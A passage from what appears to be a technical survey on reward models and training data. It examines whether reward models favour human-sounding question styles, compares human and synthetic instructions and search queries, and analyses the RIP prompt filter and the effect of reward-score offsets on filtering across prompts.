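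DynaCF raised accuracy on Hard comparisons by 8.7 points for the smaller model and 4.6 for the larger one, and barely changed it on Easy comparisons. Training took only 12% to 13% more compute. This looks like a better trade-off than patterning, but the two teams used different base models and preference data. Liu and colleagues also give no error margins, so the smaller differences could be noise.

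Neither method has been used to test human-sounding style. DynaCF would be easier to adapt, because a developer could replace the formatting rules with rewrites in another register. But the rules have an advantage over free rewriting, because they can check that every number in a mathematical answer is preserved. A rewrite that replaces a defined railway term with an everyday word would pass such a check and still change the answer.

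### Rewarding a connection to the prompt

A developer can also strengthen the influence of content instead of suppressing particular styles. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer alone. The reconstruction error indicates how much of the prompt's intent can be recovered from the answer, and they added this signal to the Bradley–Terry loss. With Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. Training the decoder took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

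The decoder picked the original answer over a stylistic rewrite up to 87.7% of the time, but it was no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. It can therefore supplement a reward model but not replace one. The rewrite test used the decoder's scores, so it does not show how much the finished reward model still responds to style.

The idea suits the railway problem well, since the prompt in that template contains the passage. A decoder could reconstruct little of the passage from the question "What must be submitted for FRA review?" but much more from a question about the deadline for recording an employee's injury. Rewording either question to sound human should make little difference if the meaning stays the same.

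## Whether human-style instructions make better training data

Removing a reward model's response to style makes sense only if that response is a mistake, which it may not be for training questions. If training on human-sounding questions produces a model that serves people better, the style is part of what makes the questions good, and at least some of their higher score is justified.

### The case for counting style as quality

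People often phrase requests differently from a language model imitating them. *CASTLE* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Airbnb, compared real searches with synthetic ones. The real searches had a median length of three words, and 34.9% had one or two. Two common methods of generating searches from property listings almost always produced about six words, and never fewer than three.

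Such a mismatch can mislead developers. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) describes a working search system where users' queries averaged 7 words and synthetic ones 10 to 20. Tests on synthetic queries suggested that over 90% of searches needed help from a language model, but only 27.8% of real searches did.

Wording also affects how well a finished system works. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) reports a setting in which a question-answering system's accuracy fell from 37.6% to 17.9% on human rewordings of the questions. A change of tone alone seems to lower performance less. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) measures how often two neural retrieval models found the relevant passages in their top five results. Making the queries more formal lowered this figure by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points, while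 making them ambiguous lowered it by 4.4 to 13.0.

A model that has seen users' wording in training should handle it better. Patel and colleagues built their instruction templates from real queries partly so that the training data would better match how people use the model. By the same argument, a railway question that sounds like it came from a person at work may be better training data than a stilted one about the same rule.

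This argument is weak because people do not have one style. Before launch, Wei and colleagues asked survey participants what they would type into a search box. The answers averaged 7.2 words, compared with 4.4 in real searches, so people were inaccurate even when imitating themselves. Someone searching a railway rulebook at work might well type "injury reporting deadline", which is closer to an MDCure search phrase. Rewriting that phrase as an FAQ question would make it less realistic for that user.

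Wei and colleagues trained models on synthetic searches matched to people's style, and the accuracy of their retrieval model rose from 79.0% to 96.7%. However, they tested it on more synthetic searches of the same kind and did not train a comparison model on searches in another style, so the gain shows that the data were useful but not whether the style contributed.

### Human-written instructions with machine-written answers

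In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) compared human and synthetic instructions directly. They took the opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations, and removed toxic conversations and duplicates. Llama-3.1-405B and Gemma-2-27B then each wrote new answers, which gave two datasets of about 453,000 pairs.

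The comparison data came from Magpie, a family of datasets with machine-written instructions. To produce each instruction, a chatbot received only the part of a chat template that comes before a user's message, and continued it by writing the message.

The researchers fine-tuned four base models and tested them on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to 80 multi-turn conversations from 1 to 10.

| Base model | Magpie (best version) | Human instructions, Llama answers | Human instructions, Gemma answers |
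|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.40 | 6.82 | 6.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.47 | 6.79 | 6.58 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.61 | 7.10 | 6.92 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 6.85 | 6.49 | 5.44 |

With Llama's answers, three of the four models did better when trained on the human instructions than on Magpie. OLMo-2 was the exception, possibly because this version of Magpie contains multi-turn conversations and the new datasets do not. With the human instructions, OLMo-2 scored higher on the first turn (7.50, compared with 7.16 for Magpie) but lower on the second.

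The datasets in this table also differ in size, and Magpie's answers came from a smaller model, Llama-3.1-70B. Ma and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test on Llama-3.1-8B with equal numbers of pairs.

| Number of pairs | Model that wrote the answers | Magpie | Human instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,052 | Llama-3.1-405B for both | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| 200,000 | Gemma-2-27B for both | 5.82 | 6.50 |
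| 300,000 | Llama-3.1-70B for Magpie, 405B for human instructions | 6.40 | 6.54 |

They conclude that the gap in the first two rows "arises solely from differences in the instructions", but selection may also have contributed. To reduce their datasets to the right size, they had a language model rate the answers and kept the highest-rated pairs. For the first row, they kept the top 11% of their own pairs but used all of the Magpie dataset.

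Still, a gain of 0.6 or 0.7 points is good evidence that these human instructions were more useful. Better answers made a larger difference. Llama-3.1-8B scored at most 4.15 when trained on the LMSYS instructions with chatbots' original 2023 answers, compared with 6.82 when trained on the same instructions with answers that Llama-3.1-405B had rewritten.

Human instructions also differ from synthetic ones in topic, purpose and difficulty, so the gain from using them may not come from their wording. The researchers' experiment in Japanese provides weak evidence for this. They translated the human instructions by machine, which replaced the original wording but kept the requests. Five models trained on the translations, with Gemma's answers, scored 1.7 to 2.5 points higher on a Japanese version of MT-Bench than the same models trained on instructions and answers from GPT-4. The GPT-4 dataset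 was much smaller, at 52,002 pairs, so this is not a clean comparison either. But the result shows that human requests can be valuable training data even after a machine has reworded them.

### Imitating the reasons people ask

If human instructions are valuable because of the situations behind them, a language model could imitate the situations instead of the wording. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* to build SynthQuestions, a dataset of a million instructions. They treat an instruction as the product of a user, the user's motive for asking, and a document that supplies the background.

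The researchers began with 690,000 instructions from seven collections of conversations, most of them with real users. Llama-3-70B gave each instruction one point for each of seven qualities it had, such as specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy. The 29,000 instructions that got all seven points formed an example set called RealQuestions. For each of these, they found a related web page and had Llama-3-70B describe who might have asked the question and why.

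The researchers reversed the process to generate new instructions. A language model read a web document, imagined a user with a motive, and wrote what that user would ask. For one document about thyroid cancer tests, it imagined a medical researcher developing a diagnostic tool and wrote a question of about 50 words that explained the weaknesses of current tests. The motive is believable, but few people would write the question that way.

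Zhu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 100,000 instructions from each of four synthetic datasets. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for answer length, SynthQuestions gave a win rate of 17.25%, OpenHermes 2.5 gave 16.09%, and the other two gave about 11%. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, OpenHermes narrowly beat SynthQuestions, 24.89% to 24.33%. The datasets also differ in their answers, so the ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, are more informative.

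| Training data for Llama-3-8B (100,000 instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | GSM8K mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 15.63 | 58.30 |
| No document, user or motive; examples on similar topics | 10.85 | 45.26 |
| No document, user or motive; random examples | 10.64 | 43.77 |
| Full method without mathematics and code documents | 15.50 | 50.34 |

In the second and third rows, Llama-3-70B generated new instructions from real examples. This is essentially few-shot prompting, and it did much worse than the full method, so imitating human instructions was not enough by itself. But the ablation removed the document, the user and the motive together, so the full method's advantage could come mostly from the variety of the web documents.

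The last row shows how much topics can matter. Leaving out the mathematics and code documents barely changed the AlpacaEval result but lowered the mathematics score by 8 points.

Difficulty probably matters too. Llama-3-70B gave full marks to only about 4% of the 690,000 collected instructions, compared with 45% of the SynthQuestions instructions before filtering. By this measure, SynthQuestions is far more demanding than what people usually ask, even though it was designed to resemble human requests. Selecting for difficulty also seems to help among real instructions. Llama-3-8B scored 16.77% after training on the 29,000 RealQuestions, but only 14.62% after training on WildChat, a much larger collection of real conversations. People wrote nearly all the instructions in both sets, so human wording cannot explain the difference.

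### Changing the wording and training on both versions

A cleaner test changes only the wording of the instructions. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) came close in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, but they made the instructions messier rather than more human.

They combined three datasets totalling 122,806 instructions and altered none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of them. Of the six kinds of alteration, one deleted common words such as "the" and "of", and the others shuffled, deleted, replaced, inserted or misspelled about a quarter of the words. The accompanying inputs and the answers stayed the same. The researchers fine-tuned four base models on each version, then tested them with both normal and altered instructions. The table compares Llama models trained on the original instructions with the same models trained on the fully altered set.

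| Model and benchmark | Normal test (%), original → altered training | Altered test (%), original → altered training |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.8 → 66.0 | 60.7 → 61.2 |
| 8B, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 63.0 → 66.2 | 56.5 → 56.8 |
| 8B, GSM8K (mathematics) | 58.4 → 58.4 | 28.1 → 27.8 |
| 70B, MMLU | 78.1 → 78.6 | 71.4 → 72.8 |
| 70B, BIG-Bench Hard | 81.8 → 81.7 | 70.1 → 70.8 |

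Training on damaged instructions did almost no harm. The one large change was a 3.2-point gain on reasoning for the 8B model. This gain is hard to interpret because the model scored 66.0% with a quarter of the instructions altered, but about 63% with half or three-quarters altered.

Alajrami and colleagues also trained the 8B model on instructions with their words shuffled. It scored 58.0% in mathematics, compared with 56.0% after training on the intact versions, a difference small enough to be noise. The researchers suggest that the model can work out the task from the input and the answer.

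This suggests that good training data doesn't need natural wording, but the benchmarks may be too insensitive to show its value. The 8B model scored 65.8% on MMLU both before fine-tuning and after training on the original instructions. If the whole dataset didn't change that score, its wording was unlikely to. Some alterations also changed the meaning, such as replacing "correct" with "following" in a question about adjective order.

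Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, replaced ordinary training text with numerical inputs that people cannot read, optimised to produce useful changes in the model. Across six models, this worked about as well as training on the original text. Data can evidently be useful without sounding human, though anyone who writes questions in words still has to choose a style.

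### Human and synthetic search queries

Wording may matter more for retrieval models, because their whole task is to match a user's words to a passage. Tamber, Kazi and colleagues (2025), in *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short*, trained a retrieval model on either human or synthetic queries. The human queries came from Bing searches in MS MARCO, a large search dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the synthetic ones.

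The researchers kept a query only if a stronger model ranked its own passage first among 20 candidates. Only 56,000 human queries passed, so they took synthetic samples of the same size and matched the passages as closely as possible. They tested the results on two MS MARCO benchmarks with nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results and reaches 100 for a perfect ranking.

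| Training queries | Number | 2019 benchmark | 2020 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.3 | 54.6 |
| Human | 56,000 | 71.6 | 73.4 |
| Synthetic, with human examples in the prompt | 56,000 | 71.7 | 70.3 |
| Synthetic, without examples | 56,000 | 70.8 | 70.5 |
| Synthetic, with human examples in the prompt | 96,000 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Synthetic, without examples | 98,000 | 74.0 | 71.8 |

With training sets of equal size, human queries gave scores about 3 points higher than synthetic ones on the 2020 benchmark and about the same on the 2019 one. Using the full synthetic sets closed most of the 2020 gap. Tamber and colleagues consider neither kind clearly better, which seems fair. Even in this comparison, a person and a language model may ask about different facts in the same passage.

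A second test compared types of synthetic query, again using equal numbers of each. Queries written as ordinary user searches gave better results than keyword queries on all six benchmarks, by 0.8 to 8.4 points. This supports the idea that natural phrasing helps, although keywords also carry less information. But showing the language model real human searches as examples did not help overall. Results were lower on four benchmarks, equal on one and higher on one than with synthetic user searches written without examples.

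The training queries did not need to match the format of the test either. On a benchmark whose queries are scientific claims, a model trained on user searches scored 75.5, while one trained on claims scored 74.7.

Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a newer generator in *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks*. They drew human Bing searches and synthetic queries from the same pool of 10,000 documents and used the same training recipe for both. The synthetic queries scored slightly higher on a broad collection of retrieval benchmarks (42.87 versus 42.18).

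One system that revises its own instructions for writing queries shows why the effect of style is hard to isolate. Its first queries for a financial search task summarised the documents instead of asking what an investor or borrower would want to know. After the system corrected this, the retrieval score rose by 23.1%. But the correction changed what the queries asked for as well as how they sounded, and the system revised its rules for judging relevance at the same time.

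### The missing railway comparison

The railway data would allow a much closer match, because each rewrite has an original with the same passage and, supposedly, the same answer. Shahgir and colleagues would need to train their small retrieval model once on the originals and once on the rewrites, keeping everything else the same.

The first step is to remove any pair whose two versions have different answers. Both models should then be trained on the same passages in the same batches, and several runs with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

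GPT-4o may also remove words that a question shares with its passage. *FormBench* (2026), a patent search benchmark, measured this with 1,500 queries. A keyword search algorithm's score fell from 0.38 to 0.29 after GPT-4o rewrote each query once, though the researchers had not checked that the queries kept their meaning. In the railway data, losing shared words could teach the retrieval model to connect everyday language with regulatory terms, or it could make the pairs harder to learn from. Recording the word overlap before and after rewriting would help explain the result.

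The test needs questions in at least two styles. One set would be the expert questions, excluding any used as examples for the generators or the rewrites. The other would ask for the same information in different words, preferably as search phrases typed by railway staff. If the rewrites help only on the first set, the benefit comes from matching the style of the expert questions.

| Expert questions | Differently worded questions | What it would imply about the higher reward scores |
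|---|---|---|
| Rewrites better | Rewrites better | Rewriting improved the questions generally, so the rise is at least partly justified |
| Rewrites better | No difference, or originals better | The rise is justified only if users write like the experts |
| No difference | No difference | The rise reflects wording that has no value for this task |
| No difference, or originals better | Originals better | The scores favour the less useful version |

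The 147 expert questions may be too few to detect a small effect. Suppose that on 20 of them, only one of the two models ranks the correct passage first. One model would have to be right on at least 15 of those 20 for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. That would be a gap of about 7 percentage points in top-1 accuracy, larger than the gap between few-shot prompting and ExpertGenQA in the original experiment.

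The result in the second row seems most likely. Natural phrasing did better than keywords in Tamber and colleagues' tests, but human examples added little, and the railway test consists of the kind of question that the rewrites imitate. In that case, the reward models' scores would be right for one group of users and wrong for another. The scores could not reflect this difference because the scoring template includes no information about who will be searching.

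Even the first row would justify only the direction of the change, not its size. If the bonus for style is too large, a vague rewrite could still score higher than a specific original.

A third training set could contain both versions of every question. Tamber and colleagues found that mixing query types did not help when the total number of queries stayed the same, but using all the queries, which meant several per passage, gave the best result on five of the six benchmarks. If the same held for the railway data, the data maker could keep both wordings and would not need to choose between them with a reward model.

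## Judging an instruction by the answers it produces

Someone building a dataset who distrusts a reward model's score for a question can score answers to the question instead. *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP). The paper uses it to choose prompts for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without running a reward model during training.

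### Three measures

Yu and colleagues assume that unclear, contradictory or nonsensical prompts tend to get poor answers, and that the answers tend to vary more because the chatbot has to guess what the user wants.

To test a prompt x, a chatbot answers it several times and a reward model r scores every answer. If y_high is the answer with the highest score and y_low the one with the lowest, the three measures are:

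- lowest reward = r(x, y_low), where higher is better
- length of the lowest-scoring answer = length(y_low), where longer is better
- reward gap = r(x, y_high) − r(x, y_low), where smaller is better

The length measure comes from earlier studies, which found that longer answers in the training pairs, including the rejected ones, went with better results.

The scores below are invented, with four answers to each prompt.

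| | "Tell me about the form." | "Which form must a railway file after an employee is injured?" |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the four answers | 6, 4, 2, 1 | 7, 6.5, 6, 5 |
| Lowest reward | 1 | 5 |
| Length of the lowest-scoring answer | 15 words | 90 words |
| Reward gap | 5 | 2 |

Suppose the filter requires a lowest reward of at least 3, a length of at least 50 words and a gap of at most 3. The vague prompt fails all three tests, and failing any one would remove it. Its best answer scored almost as well as the other prompt's, perhaps because the chatbot happened to use the right form once. The worst answers therefore separate the two prompts more clearly.

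The length test can also remove good prompts. A clear yes-or-no question would fail it even if all four answers were correct.

### Filtering 20,000 real prompts

For their main experiment, Yu and colleagues took 20,000 real user prompts from WildChat. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct answered each prompt 64 times, and ArmoRM scored the answers. The researchers tried several cut-offs and got the best results by keeping only the 4,538 prompts that were in the better half on every measure. They then trained the same Llama model with DPO, using the best and worst answers to each of these prompts as a preference pair.

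They compared RIP with seven other filters. Two used Llama 3.1-405B to judge the prompts directly, and two used automatic tags for a prompt's topics and purposes. Two more measured how difficult or surprising the preferred answer was for a language model. The last kept prompts whose best and worst answers shared many words. The table shows a selection.

| Filter | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
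|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before DPO | – | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| None | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Prompts judged useful by Llama 405B | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Widest variety of tags | 9,952 | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.4 |
| Difficulty of the preferred answer | 9,902 | 47.6 | 32.2 | 42.2 |
| Word overlap between best and worst answers | 9,904 | 49.0 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

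RIP had the best result on all three benchmarks. It did better than having a much larger model judge the prompts directly, which suggests that the answers contain information about a prompt that is hard to see in the prompt itself.

In their abstract, Yu and colleagues report gains of 9.4% on AlpacaEval 2, 8.7% on Arena-Hard and 9.9% on WildBench. The AlpacaEval 2 figure matches the difference in points between RIP and no filtering. On Arena-Hard, the gain in the table is 5.2 points, and Yu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. On WildBench, the gain is 4.1 points, which is 9.9% of the unfiltered score.

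The method also worked with a larger model. Filtering 40,000 prompts for Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct raised its AlpacaEval 2 result from 54.3% to 67.7% and its Arena-Hard score from 70.5 to 82.9.

Most of the improvement seems to come from filtering by lowest reward, and very little from filtering by gap. Without the gap test, the filter kept 6,762 prompts and the results were nearly the same (57.1%, 42.3 and 45.5). GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of the prompts show a similar pattern. It rated 31.6% of the unfiltered prompts as low quality. Filtering by lowest reward alone reduced this to 7.9%, by length alone to 14.5%, and by gap alone to 26.5%. Using all three together removed every prompt with a low rating.

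Some of the improvement may come from better preference pairs rather than better prompts, because the filter also removes pairs with a terrible rejected answer. To check this, the researchers kept all 20,000 prompts but used a less extreme rejected answer, from the 25th percentile of the scores. This change produced none of the gain on AlpacaEval 2, about half of it on Arena-Hard and nearly three-quarters of it on WildBench.

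RIP also takes much more compute than scoring each prompt once, since generating 64 answers for each of 20,000 prompts means 1.28 million answers. DPO uses some of these answers anyway to form its pairs, but someone who only wants questions for training a retrieval model would be generating them just for the filter.

### Scores from two judges

Language models grade all three of these benchmarks, so a filter that uses a reward model could select prompts that lead to answers other models score highly, without making the chatbot more useful. Longer answers don't explain the results here, since on AlpacaEval 2 the chatbot trained on RIP's selection wrote slightly shorter answers than the one trained on all the prompts.

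*CoT-Self-Instruct*, which has the same first author as *R.I.P*, gives better evidence on this point because two different models judged the results. For open-ended instructions, Yu and colleagues simplified the filter to use only the lowest reward. They found that a single threshold across the dataset changed its mix of topics, because typical scores differ between topics. So they drew each pair of example prompts from one category, generated 32 instructions from the pair, and kept the one whose lowest reward was highest. This gave 5,000 instructions.

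The table shows scores before and after filtering for a chatbot trained on each kind of instruction.

| Instructions | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo as judge (%) | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o as judge (%) | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (WildChat) | 49.1 → 57.6 | 43.0 → 44.5 | 52.7 → 59.1 | 42.6 → 41.7 |
| Self-Instruct | 52.9 → 55.2 | 46.0 → 46.1 | 51.8 → 55.6 | 39.2 → 39.5 |
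| CoT-Self-Instruct | 58.5 → 63.2 | 48.6 → 49.4 | 62.0 → 60.2 | 46.7 → 45.8 |

The researchers average the four columns and conclude that filtering helped with every kind of instruction. But nearly all of the improvement comes from GPT-4 Turbo's judgements. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average change over the two benchmarks was at most 0.3 points for any kind of instruction. At least for these open-ended requests, the benefit of filtering depends heavily on which model is judging.

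The same study also measured accuracy, which does not depend on a judge's taste. The researchers filtered synthetic maths and science problems by the lowest reward, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the remainder, and tested it on three maths tests and one science test. For problems written without a planning step, filtering from 5,000 down to 2,254 raised average accuracy from 49.5% to 54.5%. For problems written with a planning step, filtering down to 2,419 raised it from 53.0% to 56.2%. Their filter that checks each problem's target answer worked slightly better, at 57.2%.

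These gains are good evidence that low-scoring answers can help identify bad problems. A maths problem with missing information is likely to get wrong or confused solutions, and a reward model has a fair chance of giving those solutions low scores. The meaning of a low score is less clear when the request has no single correct answer.

### Data that got worse after filtering

Filtering this way can also make the trained model worse. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, applied RIP to 32,000 instructions from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. A Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO on the filtered data had a length-corrected win rate of 8.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 11.9% for the model trained on the unfiltered data. It also won fewer comparisons on the other two benchmarks.

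One likely reason is that some datasets have few bad prompts to remove. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, had Llama 3.3-70B rate the prompts in five preference datasets, and it rated more than 75% of UltraFeedback's as good or excellent. GPT-4 Turbo rated the WildChat prompts much lower; they include fragments of stories and code with no request attached. When most prompts are sensible, a filter that discards a large share of them will mostly discard useful ones. The CoT-Self-Instruct results fit this explanation, since filtering helped most with the human prompts, which the researchers describe as relatively noisy.

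The number of answers may matter too. Lee and colleagues' procedure samples only two answers per instruction, and the worse of two is a much less reliable measure than the worst of 64. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because using RIP on HelpSteer2, which also has only two answers per prompt, raised the AlpacaEval 2 result from 25.2% to 34.6%.

The cut-offs for that experiment show that the best filter for HelpSteer2 ignored the human ratings and used only the length of the lower-rated answer, a detail the main text does not mention. The filter kept prompts where even the worse answer was fairly long. This may be a reasonable sign of a substantial request, but length is still a surface feature.

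### The measures on the railway questions

Shahgir and colleagues applied RIP's measures to the original questions from their three generators. They sampled ten answers to each question with its context and averaged the results for each generator. They divided the length of the lowest-scoring answer by the length of the question and context, instead of using the answer's length alone. The last row of the table is the sum of the lowest reward and the gap.

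| Measure | MDCure | Few-shot | ExpertGenQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward (higher is better) | −8.67 | −7.87 | −7.75 |
| Length ratio (higher is better) | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Reward gap (lower is better) | 4.38 | 5.15 | 5.05 |
| Highest reward | −4.29 | −2.72 | −2.70 |

The generators rank in the same order by lowest reward and by length ratio as they do in the retrieval test, with ExpertGenQA first and MDCure last. The sizes of the differences match less well. ExpertGenQA's lead over few-shot prompting in lowest reward is only 0.12, although it had the larger lead in top-1 accuracy. With only three generators, the matching order could be luck.

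MDCure has the smallest reward gap, which is the best result on this measure, despite having the weakest retrieval result. Shahgir and colleagues suggest that its simpler questions get more consistent answers. The last row of the table shows that MDCure's best answers also scored about 1.6 points lower than the best answers for the other two generators, so its gap is small because even its best answers scored poorly. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if the answers also score well.

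MDCure's length ratio may be low simply because some of its templates restrict the length of the answer. Short answers to those questions are appropriate.

For a retrieval model, it is also a problem if a question is too easy to answer from the wrong passage, and RIP can't detect this, though it can find questions that are hard to answer well. The chatbot that answers a railway question sees the relevant passage, so it could give ten excellent answers to "What must be submitted for FRA review?" That question would do well on all three measures even though many other passages also answer it.

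A better test for this purpose would also have the chatbot answer each question from several other passages. If it could answer well from many of them, the question would be too vague.

### Can style still affect the result?

Scoring answers removes the most obvious flaw in the railway experiment, which used reward models to rate questions even though they were trained on answers. The wording of a question could still change how the reward model scores a given answer, or change the answers themselves.

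The first effect is probably small, since paraphrasing the prompts in Poolwise barely moved the scores of fixed answers.

The second could be larger. According to *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), changing a prompt's tone can affect the accuracy and length of the answer, even when the prompt's meaning stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did 3% better with a neutral tone than with a rude one. If a friendlier or more formal question gets a longer reply, it could pass RIP's length test for that reason alone.

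Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, tested rewording on a larger scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each of 12,000 instructions ten times by paraphrasing it, changing its register, making it vaguer, or adding irrelevant background or typos. Qwen-plus answered every version, and Grok-4-fast graded the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions whose grades varied more between versions had lower average grades, and the amount of variation between versions accounted for 70% of the variation in average grades.

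This fits RIP's assumption that poor answers and varied answers go together. Part of the pattern is unavoidable, though, because when an instruction's answers average close to 100, their scores have little room to vary. Some of the variation is also chance, because the study used only one answer per version. The study also pools harmless paraphrases with typos and distractions, so it does not show how much style contributes.

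Xie and colleagues then had a language model add technical terms and explicit directions, such as a request for bullet points, to instructions. On programming tasks, this reduced the variation in grades by 40.7%. A similar addition might shrink RIP's reward gap by making the answers more alike, without necessarily making the instruction more useful for training. Human-sounding rewrites of the railway questions could have the opposite effect if they replace technical terms with everyday words.

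Lee and colleagues' main experiment is the closest test of whether rewriting an instruction raises its RIP measures. They tried to repair weak instructions instead of deleting them. Whenever the worse of two answers scored below 0.13 with ArmoRM, GPT-4o rated the instruction on seven criteria, such as clarity, completeness and safety, and rewrote it to fix the problems. The chatbot then answered the new version, and the process repeated up to three times. The average lowest reward rose from 0.100 to 0.114.

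Some of this rise could be luck. The procedure picks instructions that happened to get a bad answer and then samples new answers, which would raise the average even if the instruction stayed the same. However, the researchers compared original and rewritten instructions using equal numbers of answers, and the rewritten ones still did better, especially where the original was poor.

Some rewrites also changed an instruction's intent, not just its style. One instruction was "How long is the needle inside the monkey's ear?", which nobody can answer without more context. GPT-4o turned it into a much better but different question, about the typical length of needles used in veterinary procedures on monkeys' ears. When people compared 60 instructions with their rewrites, they judged that 66.7% kept the same intent, 21.7% changed it slightly and 8.3% changed it substantially, with no majority on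 the rest.

Training results suggest that these changes in content were useful. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates for the same Llama model trained with DPO.

| Treatment of the instructions | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 11.9 |
| Generic paraphrase | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o rewrites for quality, without ratings | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o rewrites for quality, with ratings | 19.5 |

Rewriting instructions to fix problems helped, but paraphrasing alone did not. Lee and colleagues did not report reward measures for the paraphrases. If those measures had also risen, RIP would have rewarded wording that made the training data slightly worse.

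They also checked which improvements in an instruction went with a higher lowest reward. Greater specificity had almost no relationship with it (a correlation of 0.015), and even the strongest correlation, for safety, was only 0.091. Specificity separates a useful retrieval question from a vague one, so filtering the railway questions by lowest reward could easily miss that difference.

A direct test on the railway data would need answers to both versions of each question. GPT-4o could answer each version ten times, and a reward model could score every answer twice, once with the original question and once with the human-sounding rewrite. If the worst answers to the originals averaged −8 and the worst answers to the rewrites averaged −6, whichever version the reward model saw, the rewording would have affected the score by changing the answers.

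The next step would be to check those answers against the passage. If the answers to the rewrites contained fewer mistakes, their higher scores would be justified. If both sets were equally correct and complete, the 2-point difference would come from the answers' style, and RIP would have the same problem as scoring the questions directly.

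## Selecting data across many prompts by reward score

Data makers often apply one reward-score cut-off to thousands of different prompts, whether they score the prompts directly or score the answers to them, as RIP does. But reward models trained on preference pairs learn to rank answers to the same prompt, and most benchmarks test only that.

### Why preference training leaves score levels open

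Suppose someone adds a constant c(x) to every score for a prompt x, with a different constant for each prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For two answers to the same prompt, the constant cancels:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Bradley–Terry training uses only this difference, so r and r′ have the same loss and rank the answers to each prompt in the same order. The preference data give no reason to choose one over the other. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a paper on combining several reward models, points out that this makes combined scores unreliable, since the lower of two models' scores for an answer means little if the models use different constants.

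The same freedom can change what a filter keeps. In the invented scores below, the offset adds 4 points to both answers about the router.

| Prompt | Answer | Original score | Score with offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to reset a router | Good | 3 | 7 |
| How to reset a router | Poor | 1 | 5 |
| A short poem about rain | Good | 2 | 2 |
| A short poem about rain | Poor | 0 | 0 |

The good answer scores 2 points higher than the poor one on both prompts, with or without the offset, so the predicted preference stays at 88%. A filter that keeps the top two of the four answers selects both good ones without the offset, but with the offset it selects both answers about the router, including the poor one. A fixed threshold of 2 would keep two answers without the offset and three with it.

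An offset therefore doesn't affect the result when a developer picks the best of several answers to one prompt or compares two chatbots on the same prompts, but it does when someone keeps the top fraction of a mixed dataset or every example scoring above a threshold.

Developers can constrain the level of each prompt's scores in several ways. Regression on human ratings does so directly, because shifting all of a prompt's scores away from its ratings increases the squared error. Annotators could also compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory does not require both answers in a pair to share a prompt. Answers to different prompts also tend to differ more in quality, which should make annotators' choices more reliable.

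*Helping or Herding?* uses a third method, a small penalty on the square of r(chosen) + r(rejected), which pulls the midpoint of each pair's scores towards zero. The score levels are then no longer arbitrary, but a pair of excellent answers is pulled towards the same midpoint as a pair of poor ones.

### Selecting 30% of the HelpSteer answers

A reward model trained only on pairs of answers to the same prompt still sets an overall score level for each prompt's answers. That level could reflect quality, even though the loss does not require it to. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed the Poolwise protocol to test whether it does. The protocol uses a pool of answers to many prompts, and each answer has a quality label that does not come from the reward model. The reward model scores every answer, then the protocol keeps a fixed fraction with the highest scores and reports their average label.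 It reports accuracy within prompts separately.

The main test used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, the 2023 predecessor of Nvidia's HelpSteer2. Each prompt had four answers, and one annotator had rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each selected 30% of the answers, or 454.

A random selection would have an average rating of 2.83, and the best possible selection 3.73. The six models' selections averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, which is 41% to 56% of the possible improvement over random selection. Raw reward scores were clearly useful for filtering across prompts, at least for answers.

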